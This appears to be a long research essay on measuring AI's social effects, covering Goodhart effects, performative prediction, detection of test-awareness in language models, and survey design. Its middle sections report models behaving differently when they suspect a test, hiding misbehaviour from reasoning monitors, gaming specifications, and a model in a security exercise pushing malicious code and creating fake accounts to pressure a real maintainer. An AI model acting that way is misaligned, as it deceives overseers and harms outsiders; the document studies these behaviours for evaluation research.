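*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much weight a decision-maker should give to a score that people can manipulate. In one numerical example, people's natural action (what they would do without gaming) and their gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. A naive decision-maker gives the score a weight of 1, which would be correct if nobody gamed it. Someone who keeps re-estimating the weight from new data ends up at 0.68. The best weight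 is lower still, at 0.59, because people put less effort into gaming a score that counts for less. But that weight is hard to stick to, because the data people produce under it would justify raising it to 0.74.

If the decision-maker corrects for the average amount of gaming, the same model gives a mean squared error of 1 under the naive weight, which is no better than ignoring the score. The error falls to 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and to 0.29 at 0.59, so most of the gain comes from noticing that people respond and re-estimating the weight. A score that people game can still remove about 70% of the uncertainty if the decision-maker gives it less weight.

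### The thermostat

A measure can also stop correlating with a cause when nobody is gaming it and the cause still works. In 2003 Milton Friedman compared the US Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to a thermostat. A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel when it is cold outside and less when it is warm, so the indoor temperature hardly changes. A statistician who didn't know about the thermostat would find that the indoor temperature stays nearly the same however much fuel is burned, and might conclude that the furnace has no effect, even though the house would get cold in winter without it.

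Suppose the temperature outside varies with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and each unit of heating makes the room one degree warmer. The thermostat offsets the weather, apart from random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The correlation between heating and indoor temperature is then about 0.1, and a simple regression would give an estimate of about 0.01 degrees of warming per unit of heating, a hundredth of the true effect. A statistician who also has weather records can recover the true effect, because the thermostat's errors change the heating independently of the weather. If the thermostat were perfect, heating would exactly offset the weather, and no analysis of the records could separate their effects.

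Correlations can fail to reveal AI's influence when AI is keeping a quantity stable. If a company's AI agents adjusted prices, refunds and waiting times to keep complaints at 2% of orders, the complaint rate would show almost no correlation with the agents' actions, even though those actions determine it. A measure that stays flat could mean either that nothing is affecting the quantity or that something is controlling it well.

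### When repeated re-estimation settles

A prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and ask what happens if the bank keeps retraining its model on data the model helped produce.

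Their answer depends on two definitions. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so that re-estimating it changes nothing. Sensitivity, written ε, limits how strongly the world responds. If two models have parameters θ and θ′, and using them produces the data distributions D(θ) and D(θ′), then

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

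They measure the distance between distributions as the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth. Re-estimation converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here γ is a lower bound on how sharply the penalty for errors curves around its minimum, and β is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of that penalty changes when the parameters or the data change. After each round, the distance to the stable model is at most εβ/γ times its previous value. For a statistician who estimates an average with squared errors, β and γ are equal and the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that a one-point change in the published figure must move the real one by less than a point.

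Suppose an agency publishes the share of companies that let AI make hiring decisions, and companies copy one another. Without publication, the share would be 4%. If each published percentage point adds 0.2 points to the real share, the first three reports show 4%, 4.8% and 4.96%, and the share settles at 5%. If each point adds 0.9, the share eventually settles at 40% but has reached only 26% after ten reports. If each point adds a full point or more, the share climbs until it hits some ceiling. Companies respond to the statistic in all three cases, but only in the first could the agency reasonably ignore the response. Researchers therefore need to estimate how large the response is, because reactivity alone is not enough reason to dismiss a measure.

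A stable figure is accurate, but it describes a world that the measure has already changed. When the share settles at 40%, 40% of companies do let AI make hiring decisions, but nine tenths of them do so because of the reports. The final figure alone doesn't show what would have happened without publication.

Re-estimation can also cycle without ever settling. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with an abrupt response, similar to a traffic forecast that every driver acts on. Drivers all avoid a road that is forecast to be jammed, leaving it empty, and all take it when it is forecast to be clear. A forecaster who always predicts the previous day's outcome will therefore be wrong every day. Even when a stable model exists, it may not be the most accurate one. In another example, the outcome of a coin toss depends partly on the prediction, and the forecaster with the smallest error makes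 bolder predictions than the stable model would, because these make the coin more predictable. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy thus has a reason to influence events.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the approach replaces assumptions about what people want with the assumption that the data respond smoothly. It therefore covers drivers, companies and AI systems, whether or not they have motives, as long as a small change in the model never causes a large jump in behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the definitions so that the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its internal parameters. That fits official statistics better, since companies react to the figure an agency publishes and know little about how the agency calculated it.

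### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extends this kind of reasoning to a whole society. Christiano compares persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is not enough for the second task, because nobody can quickly check whether the help was any good. Christiano sees the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their control over resources.

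The argument is that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue, and many institutions favour them. Machine learning widens the gap because it can test huge numbers of strategies against anything measurable. People try to use this power by setting proxies, such as profit for the value a company provides or the number of complaints for the quality of policing. The proxies work for a time, but later it becomes easier to raise profits by manipulating customers and to cut complaints by suppressing them. People notice these problems and repair the proxies until the system is too complex for human reasoning. They then leave the repairs to trial and error as well, which again selects for something easy to measure.

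Christiano expects that people really would get richer for a while, and that the system would optimise for apparent prosperity, among other things. People might never all agree that something has gone wrong. The argument is hard to test because good headline figures would fit both a healthy society and a failing one. Evidence would have to come from cases where both a proxy and a better measure of the same thing are available. For crime, for example, police records can be compared with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims.

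The argument also depends on how strongly AI optimises for measurable goals. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, whose author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, summarises it as a claim that AI will optimise these goals well past the point where they match what people want. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* questions whether the pressure to do so is that strong. It argues that politicians feel little pressure to pursue measurable results, since they ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP. One response in the same discussion is that human reasoning has so far had almost no competition in steering the future, and could lose influence relative to AI even if AI also makes people better at steering.

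Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, thought the slow decline would not last. He expected that if people had fairly well-behaved AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo much of the manipulation, and that if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control almost entirely. Christiano agreed that the period could look brief to an onlooker. A short decline would leave less time to build a record of it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might not take the work back from AI: they may have no comparably efficient alternative, and they may be unsure whether things are going well. Better measures could remove some of that doubt.

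### What a more capable optimizer changes

An adaptive optimizer picks actions to score well on some objective and changes them as conditions change. People and companies already do this, so AI does not introduce a new mechanism into any of these models, but it could change the quantities in them. Manheim and Garrabrant expect Goodhart effects to matter more as more optimization power is applied to a proxy, but extra capability does not have the same effect in every model.

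Suppose an AI system drafts plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value plus a random error, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. On average, the best-scoring of 100 plans will score about 3.5 and have a true value of about 1.8. The best-scoring of 10,000 will score about 5.4 and have a true value of about 2.7. With the wider search, the score overstates the chosen plan's value by more, but the plan is also better. A company that cares about results and discounts the score properly has no reason to limit the search.

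Rare large errors change this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. To see how harm can arise, suppose the scores are exact except for one plan in 1,000, which has a flaw that adds 10 points. Among 100 plans there is usually no flawed one, and the top-scoring plan is worth about 2.3 on average. Among 10,000 there are about ten flawed plans, and one of them almost always scores highest. The average worth of the top-scoring plan then falls to about 1.5, so the wider search leads to a worse plan as well as a more misleading score.

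A more capable controller is also harder to detect in the data. If the thermostat's mistakes had a standard deviation of 5 degrees instead of 1, the correlation between heating and indoor temperature would be 0.45 instead of 0.1. An organisation that replaced a clumsy manager with a precise AI system could therefore look uncontrolled in a simple statistical analysis.

If companies need three years to learn how to game an annual survey, researchers get a few informative readings first, whereas if AI agents need only a week, there may be none. But a slow response can mislead an agency that re-estimates too early and mistakes a temporary figure for the final one. Learning is the more serious difficulty. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever it is used, but a system that learns may react differently the second time it meets the same rule. Re-estimation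 might still settle, but their proof no longer guarantees it.

Easier gaming has the least obvious effect, because it can make a measure either more or less informative. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the loss of information depends on the stakes multiplied by the differences in gaming ability. Suppose that natural action accounts for half the variance in lenders' scores, and that AI then makes gaming three times as easy for everyone, which has the same effect as tripling the stakes. If all lenders buy the same software and the differences in ability shrink to a fifth of their former size, natural action accounts for 74% of the variance and the regulator learns more than before. If only the largest lenders can afford the software and the differences double, the share falls to about 3%.

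## Do AI systems and the firms around them respond to being measured?

Theory can describe what happens to a measure when the thing being measured responds to it, but researchers still have to find out whether and how strongly it responds. With AI, the answer depends on whether they are studying a model, its developer or an organisation that uses it. A language model might act differently when its input looks like a test, its developer might publish only the best results, and an organisation that uses it might report whatever suits its managers. Researchers have studied the models most closely, although models' reactions to tests have the weakest connection to social statistics.

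### Can models tell a test from ordinary use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 language models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and then answered up to five questions about it, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers picked the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one can do little better than chance for another.

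They summarise the scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and then 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but the lowest score came from a small Haiku model and the highest from a much larger Opus model, so size may explain part of the gain.

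Some of these steps are small compared with the errors the method can introduce. A poor choice of questions can lower a model's score by up to 0.08, and about 11% of the variance in scores for real transcripts depended on which model wrote the replies. Li and colleagues devised a correction for the second problem, but the figures for the 12 models do not include it. The upward trend is plausible, but a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two models means little by itself.

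A high AUROC matters for testing only if models behave differently when they detect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it does not classify as tests and in none of those it does. With an AUROC of 0.89, it could correctly classify about 80% of tests and mistake 20% of ordinary conversations for tests. Testers would then record misbehaviour in about 2% of cases, compared with a rate of about 8% in ordinary use. With an AUROC of 0.76, the figures would be roughly 3% and 7%. If the classification had no effect on the model's behaviour, both rates would be 10% whatever the AUROC.

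Li and colleagues measured only models' ability to recognise tests. They did not measure the tendency to act on that recognition, which they consider harder to measure at present. They treat their figures as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

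The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed case (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The models could not reliably tell the test from real use, so the result is more informative than the same result from an obvious test.

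### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model may recognise a test, write that it has recognised one, and change its behaviour as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish between these three, since one need not lead to the next.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined whether six models whose internals anyone can inspect recognize tests, and whether their answers show it. It applied probes, which are simple formulas, to the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the prompts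 that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce such a sign. Counting how often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor measure of whether its activations distinguish tests from real use.

Researchers can also alter the activations and see what changes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed them in the test-like direction in four models, three showed more signs of awareness in their answers, but this result concerns only what models write about tests, not how they behave in them. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) reported the more worrying result that altering the activations changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a related experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then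 adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

Knecht and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Kaplan's summary, they found that saying it is being tested has little effect on such a model's behaviour.

The two sets of results are compatible. The activation studies show that artificially strengthening or weakening a signal inside a model can influence its behaviour. Knecht and colleagues instead studied remarks that models make unprompted. A model could write that it suspected a test and carry on as before, while another could adjust its behaviour without writing anything. Changing the signal artificially may also affect more than awareness, since strong changes made some of Heidari and colleagues' models return empty or broken text. Models can therefore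 respond to testing, and stated awareness is a poor guide to the size of the response, but these studies do not establish how large it is in a typical test. Kaplan's own experiments with two small models found no sign of a response. After training on harmful advice, the models changed as much on questions that looked like tests as on others, though Kaplan does not rule out an effect.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models both recognize a test and act on that recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses the company's safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models. Reviewers with access to the model's activations found that in 43% of audit transcripts it internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.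 Cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The 43% would include cases where the model double-checks a file because it suspects a test and cases where it declines to commit fraud for that reason, but only the second kind would make the model look much safer than it is.

Models can also respond to measurement without recognising that they are being tested, because developers use measurements in training. Kaplan describes a study by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model during training whenever another model, reading its written reasoning, caught it misbehaving. The model kept misbehaving, but its reasoning came to look innocent. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and gave it further safety training on chat-style prompts. It then looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved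 when it worked as an agent. These cases of Goodhart's law are better evidence of reactivity than any detection score, because in each the measure improved while the misbehaviour it was meant to track continued.

### The replay of a security incident

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.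 AISI's security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. If it attacked only because it believed the maintainer wasn't real, the test exaggerated the danger to real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulated setting. They stopped the model just before the attack, edited its summary of the work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let it continue. Mythos 5 attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

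When the researchers instead asked the model directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An evaluator who relied on questions would therefore have reached a much more reassuring conclusion than one who watched the model work. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

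Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Later Anthropic models almost never did (1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5). But they were also much more likely to reason that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or had become better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

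If test recognition alone explained the fall in the attack rate from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% for Opus 5, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs. This assumes that Opus 5 never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. Under those assumptions, if it suspected a test less often, some of the improvement must be real. Researchers cannot determine the true figure from the transcripts, because a model may suspect a test without writing so, but the calculation makes it harder to dismiss the whole improvement as an artefact.

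Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked partly because it assumed nothing was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues still regard such attacks as evidence of a problem, because the model was acting outside its instructions either way and because some models have claimed to be in a simulation when they were not.

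Sometimes a model's awareness of being tested keeps evaluators from measuring it. The AISI researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### What developers choose to show

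Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 openly available models together received less than a third. Developers can use this data to train models for the kinds of prompts that voters submit.

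Publishing only the best of many scores also selects for luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would gradually correct this.

The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but they had already run into a related problem with Llama 4. The version that reached second place turned out to be one that Meta had tuned for conversation but had not released. The released version came 32nd. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The site has since become a company that sells evaluation services, so it earns money from the industry whose models it ranks.

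Developers also influence what outside evaluators can publish. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted a review of its risk report by METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, but did neither. The review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the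 company believes.

In another case Anthropic did use its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers. Keeping commercial secrets is different from gaming a test, but in both cases the company being assessed has decided how much others can check.

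Some of the richest data on how people use AI come from developers, who have an incentive to filter what they publish. The Anthropic Economic Index and the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations both use records that Anthropic holds. The conversation study reported unflattering findings, which is some evidence against heavy filtering, but the incentive to filter would grow if regulators or investors began to act on such figures.

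### What organisations report

Some companies that want their staff to use AI rank them by how much they use it. Press reports in May 2026 described employees gaming these rankings. An easy way to do this is to give an AI system work that nobody needs. If everyone started at the same level and a tenth of the staff tripled their use this way, the company's total use would rise by a fifth with no change in useful work. Measuring adoption by volume would count this unneeded use. Treating adoption as a sign of lost human influence would be even more misleading, because these employees are using AI to satisfy a manager and have handed over no decisions that matter.

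Companies have a reason to understate the role of AI when they file layoff notices. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its mass-layoff notice form for larger employers to tick if technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoffs. Employers who tick it must specify the technology, such as AI. Bloomberg reported that nearly a year later no company had ticked the box, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among those that had filed notices. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts announced across the United States in 2025 for which employers had given AI as a reason.

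A count of zero could have several explanations. AI may have caused few mass layoffs in New York in that period. Managers may not know whether AI caused a particular cut, especially if they expect future savings from it or stop replacing people who leave. Or they may see no benefit in ticking a box that could bring bad publicity, whereas telling investors about AI makes a company look efficient. The contrast with the national count suggests that the audience affects what companies report, but it can't show how much, because the two counts cover different places and types of announcement.

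In both examples, employees and managers are reacting to rewards and penalties, as they did when companies had reasons to be discreet about moving jobs abroad. Their reports are about AI, but the AI systems themselves don't have to respond to being measured. A researcher can often predict the direction of the error by asking who will see the figure and what they might do with it. The two examples show that the direction can differ between two measures of AI use in the same company.

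### From a model's test to a national statistic

Evidence that models behave differently in tests cannot, by itself, show that social statistics about AI will be unreliable. In a national survey, an interviewer can ask people whether they have looked for work in the past four weeks without involving a model, and no model's training depends on the answers. A model's score on EvalDetectBench has no bearing on the resulting unemployment rate.

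A model's own response can distort such a statistic only if the model produces or influences the record, its training or instructions favour certain values in the record, and it can reach those values without changing what the record describes. An agent meets all three conditions if it logs a hospital's waiting times and the hospital judges its performance by them.

| Record | Who or what produces it | What a good figure brings | Whose response could distort it |
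|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey of employment | People answering an interviewer | Almost nothing to the household | Hardly anyone's |
| Layoff notice | Managers | Less bad publicity | Managers' |
| Leaderboard of AI use | Staff, through their use of AI | Standing at work | Staff's |
| Waiting times logged by an agent | The agent | A better score for agent and hospital | The agent's and the hospital's |
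| Prices in a market where agents trade | Agents and people | Profit | Both |

An AI agent can distort a statistic without recognising that anyone is compiling it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied how often models meet the letter of an objective in ways its designers did not intend. Models that used more reasoning exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often, but they hardly ever mentioned that they might be in a test. Some may have been aware of this without writing it down. Still, a measured objective and a flaw in the measure could be enough to produce the behaviour, and agents in ordinary workplaces often encounter both.

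In many cases people and AI systems would share responsibility. If a hospital tells an agent to keep recorded waits below four hours, the agent finds a way to meet the target under pressure the hospital created, much as a clerk would have done. A newer case is an agent that alters records when nobody wants it to. AISI's incident makes that possibility harder to dismiss, because Mythos 5 went far outside its instructions to complete its task. But it did so in a cybersecurity exercise with its safeguards off, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on how far their findings apply to other kinds of work.

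Even a small distortion could mislead researchers if it spreads with the technology. Suppose 10% of appointments start late at every clinic, and AI agents wrongly log a fifth of the late ones as rescheduled by the patient. Clinics with an agent then report 8%. As the share of clinics with agents grows from zero to half, the national figure falls from 10% to 9%, and a researcher might conclude that AI has made clinics more punctual. Kaplan argues that a constant bias in the AI judges used to score changes in a model's behaviour would cancel out in a comparison over time. The bias in the clinics' records doesn't cancel out, because it grows as more clinics adopt agents.

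Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. If 1,000 clinics each report a figure with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the errors largely cancel and the national average is typically off by less than 0.2 points. If all the clinics use the same agent and their figures all contain the same 5-point error, the average is off by 5 points, although the clinics would still be ranked correctly.

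The override rate is one of the more easily distorted proxies for human influence. If a developer trains an agent on whether staff accept its advice, the training rewards a low override rate, which the agent can achieve by giving better advice or by making bad advice more convincing. The time an official has for each case is harder to distort as long as managers set it, but it would become vulnerable too if an agent both scheduled the work and kept the log.

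## Does AI change society faster than a baseline can form?

A record has to be long enough to show a change, even if nobody distorts it. Staff at the Halley research station in Antarctica had recorded ozone for two decades before anyone knew the record would matter. The US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey only in September 2023. Whether three years of data is too little depends on how fast the measured quantity changes, how much the readings fluctuate and how long people need to act once they know about a change.

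### How many years a trend takes to show

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how many years of monthly readings researchers need to tell a steady trend from chance variation:

years needed = [3.3 × (noise ÷ yearly trend) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Noise is the standard deviation of fluctuations around the trend, and φ is the correlation between one month's fluctuation and the next. After that many years, researchers have a 90% chance of detecting the trend at the usual 95% confidence level.

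The margin of error on a trend shrinks in proportion to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2, so solving for the length gives the exponent of 2/3. Researchers count a trend as real if the estimate is more than twice its standard error, and the factor of 3.3 is large enough for nine out of ten estimates to pass that test. The correlation matters because high months tend to follow one another, and a run of them looks like the start of a trend. With noise of 10% and a trend of 0.5% a year, researchers need about 16 years of data if the fluctuations are independent and about 23 if φ is 0.5.

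If the trend is ten times faster, at 5% a year, detection takes only about 5 years. Weatherhead and colleagues were concerned with planning monitoring stations and did not calculate how much time would remain to act, but we can work it out from their formula if we assume that serious harm begins once the quantity has changed by 50%. The slow trend reaches that point in 100 years and takes 23 years to detect, while the fast trend reaches it in 10 years and takes 5 to detect. A faster change can be detected with fewer years of data, but it leaves a smaller share of the time before serious harm in which to respond.

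The faster a trend moves, the larger the share of the time before it reaches the harmful level that researchers need to detect it. This share grows with the cube root of the trend's speed. With the same noise, a trend of about 38% a year would reach the harmful level just as researchers became confident that it existed, about 16 months after it began. The formula is only rough for such a short record.

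Publishing survey results also takes time. The Census Bureau asked households about AI in June 2025 and released the answers in April 2026, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). This ten-month delay hardly matters in the slow case, but in the fast case it takes up about a sixth of the remaining five years.

### What a baseline is worth

The calculation so far assumes that the record begins when the trend does. A longer record helps because it establishes the level from which the trend departs. If researchers know that level exactly, and know when the trend began, the standard error of the trend halves and the time they need to detect it falls by about 37%. In the fast case, they need 3 years instead of 5. Under these assumptions, researchers without a baseline can still detect the trend, but it takes them longer.

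A level shift, a sudden jump in a data series, has the opposite effect. It can happen when a station replaces an instrument or a statistical agency rewords a question. If researchers know when the jump happened but not how large it was, they have to estimate its size from the same data as the trend, and the two are easy to confuse. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a jump halfway through the record increases the time needed to detect a trend the most, by up to 59%. The table applies their method to several kinds of record, all with 10% noise. The figures for a long baseline and for yearly readings extend the method to cases they did not work out.

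| Record | Years to detect a trend of 0.5% a year (harm after 100) | Years to detect a trend of 5% a year (harm after 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, starting with the trend | 23 | 5 |
| Monthly, after a long baseline | 15 | 3 |
| Monthly, with half the noise | 15 | 3 |
| Monthly, with a level shift halfway | 37 | 8 |
| One equally noisy reading a year | 37 | 8 |

Rewording a survey question is a minor problem when a trend is slow, but when the trend is fast, it can reduce the time left to act from five years to two.

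Governments face a related choice, which the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. If they act on early evidence, their measures may be unnecessary or useless, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act too late. Accepting weaker evidence would save little time in this example. If officials treated a trend as real once the estimate exceeded one standard error instead of two, they would detect the fast trend after 4 years instead of 5. But when there was no trend, they would raise a false alarm about a third of the time instead of one time in twenty. Halving the noise would save twice as much time without any extra false alarms.

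### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a linear trend, and AI adoption has not followed one. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the Census Bureau's original series on business use of AI. The slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg estimated that date from the same data, so it is exploratory. Still, a statistician who had planned a survey from the early slope would have expected to need a record more than twice as long as the later slope required.

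Social change may also reverse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for extrapolating present trends and leaving out the resistance that AI may provoke. Political movements, conflict or changing attitudes to AI could make its spread branch, reverse or jump. Jumps are often easy to see, as in the unemployment figures for April 2020, but reversals are harder to detect because a straight line fitted to a quantity that rises for three years and then falls for three may show no trend.

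Researchers also have to know how noisy the readings are before they can say how long a record they need. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of ozone readings at Tateno in Japan, where the formula gives an estimate of about 14 years. With only two years of data to estimate φ, the true answer could be anywhere from 9 to 20 years. For the fast trend above, the same method with two years of data would give a range of 3 to 8 years. Officials could use up two of their ten years and still not know whether they would get a result in time.

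### A survey question that changed twice

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 US businesses every two weeks. Until October 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November, it began asking about use in "any of its business functions" instead. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes how the share answering yes went from about 10% to 17%. Few businesses had started using AI in those weeks, and most of the increase came from counting uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had left out.

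Under the old wording, the business survey put adoption at 5% to 7%, and several early papers mistakenly concluded that AI was spreading slowly among firms. Surveys of workers, by contrast, found that 35% to 40% used AI in their jobs. The economists at the St. Louis Fed compared these figures with a European survey in which the share of firms using AI for any purpose is, on average, five times the share using it in production. If the same pattern held in the United States, the 7% measured in early 2025 would correspond to 34% of firms using AI for any purpose. That is twice what the new question found, possibly because the European survey names eight specific technologies, which reminds people of uses they might overlook.

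The new question is a more valid measure of how many firms use AI at all, but the Bureau lost part of its baseline by adopting it. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist opposed the change because the Bureau would no longer be able to track growth from 2023 to 2025. Ramp, a corporate-card company that publishes its own index of AI spending, supports the new wording.

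Statisticians can limit this loss by running the old and new instruments side by side. In a ten-year example from Weatherhead and colleagues, a level shift halfway through makes the estimated trend 1.8 times as uncertain as it would be without the shift, and good comparison measurements reduce this factor to 1.2. A survey agency could get such measurements by asking half its sample the old question and half the new one for a few months. The Census Bureau's published series do not overlap. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown halted collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, and the Bureau introduced the new wording a few days later.

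Ignoring the break would be worse than losing the older data. Fitting one straight line to the whole series, from September 2023 to October 2026, would overstate growth by roughly 3 percentage points a year, because it would count the seven-point jump as growth.

The survey question changed again in October 2026. A presidential order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", though it kept the existing legal definition (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). Since 19 October the survey has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The share of businesses that did not know whether they used it then rose to 13.9%, though nobody has established a link to the new name (IBTimes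 UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026). If some of those businesses would previously have answered yes, measured adoption will fall even though none of them has stopped using AI.

The survey nonetheless shows that eleven months of data can reveal clear growth when the sample is large. Between the two changes, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Bureau data reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Estimates for smaller groups are less reliable. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show adoption among the largest firms falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Under the broader question, the figure for those firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

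### Developers who would not work without AI

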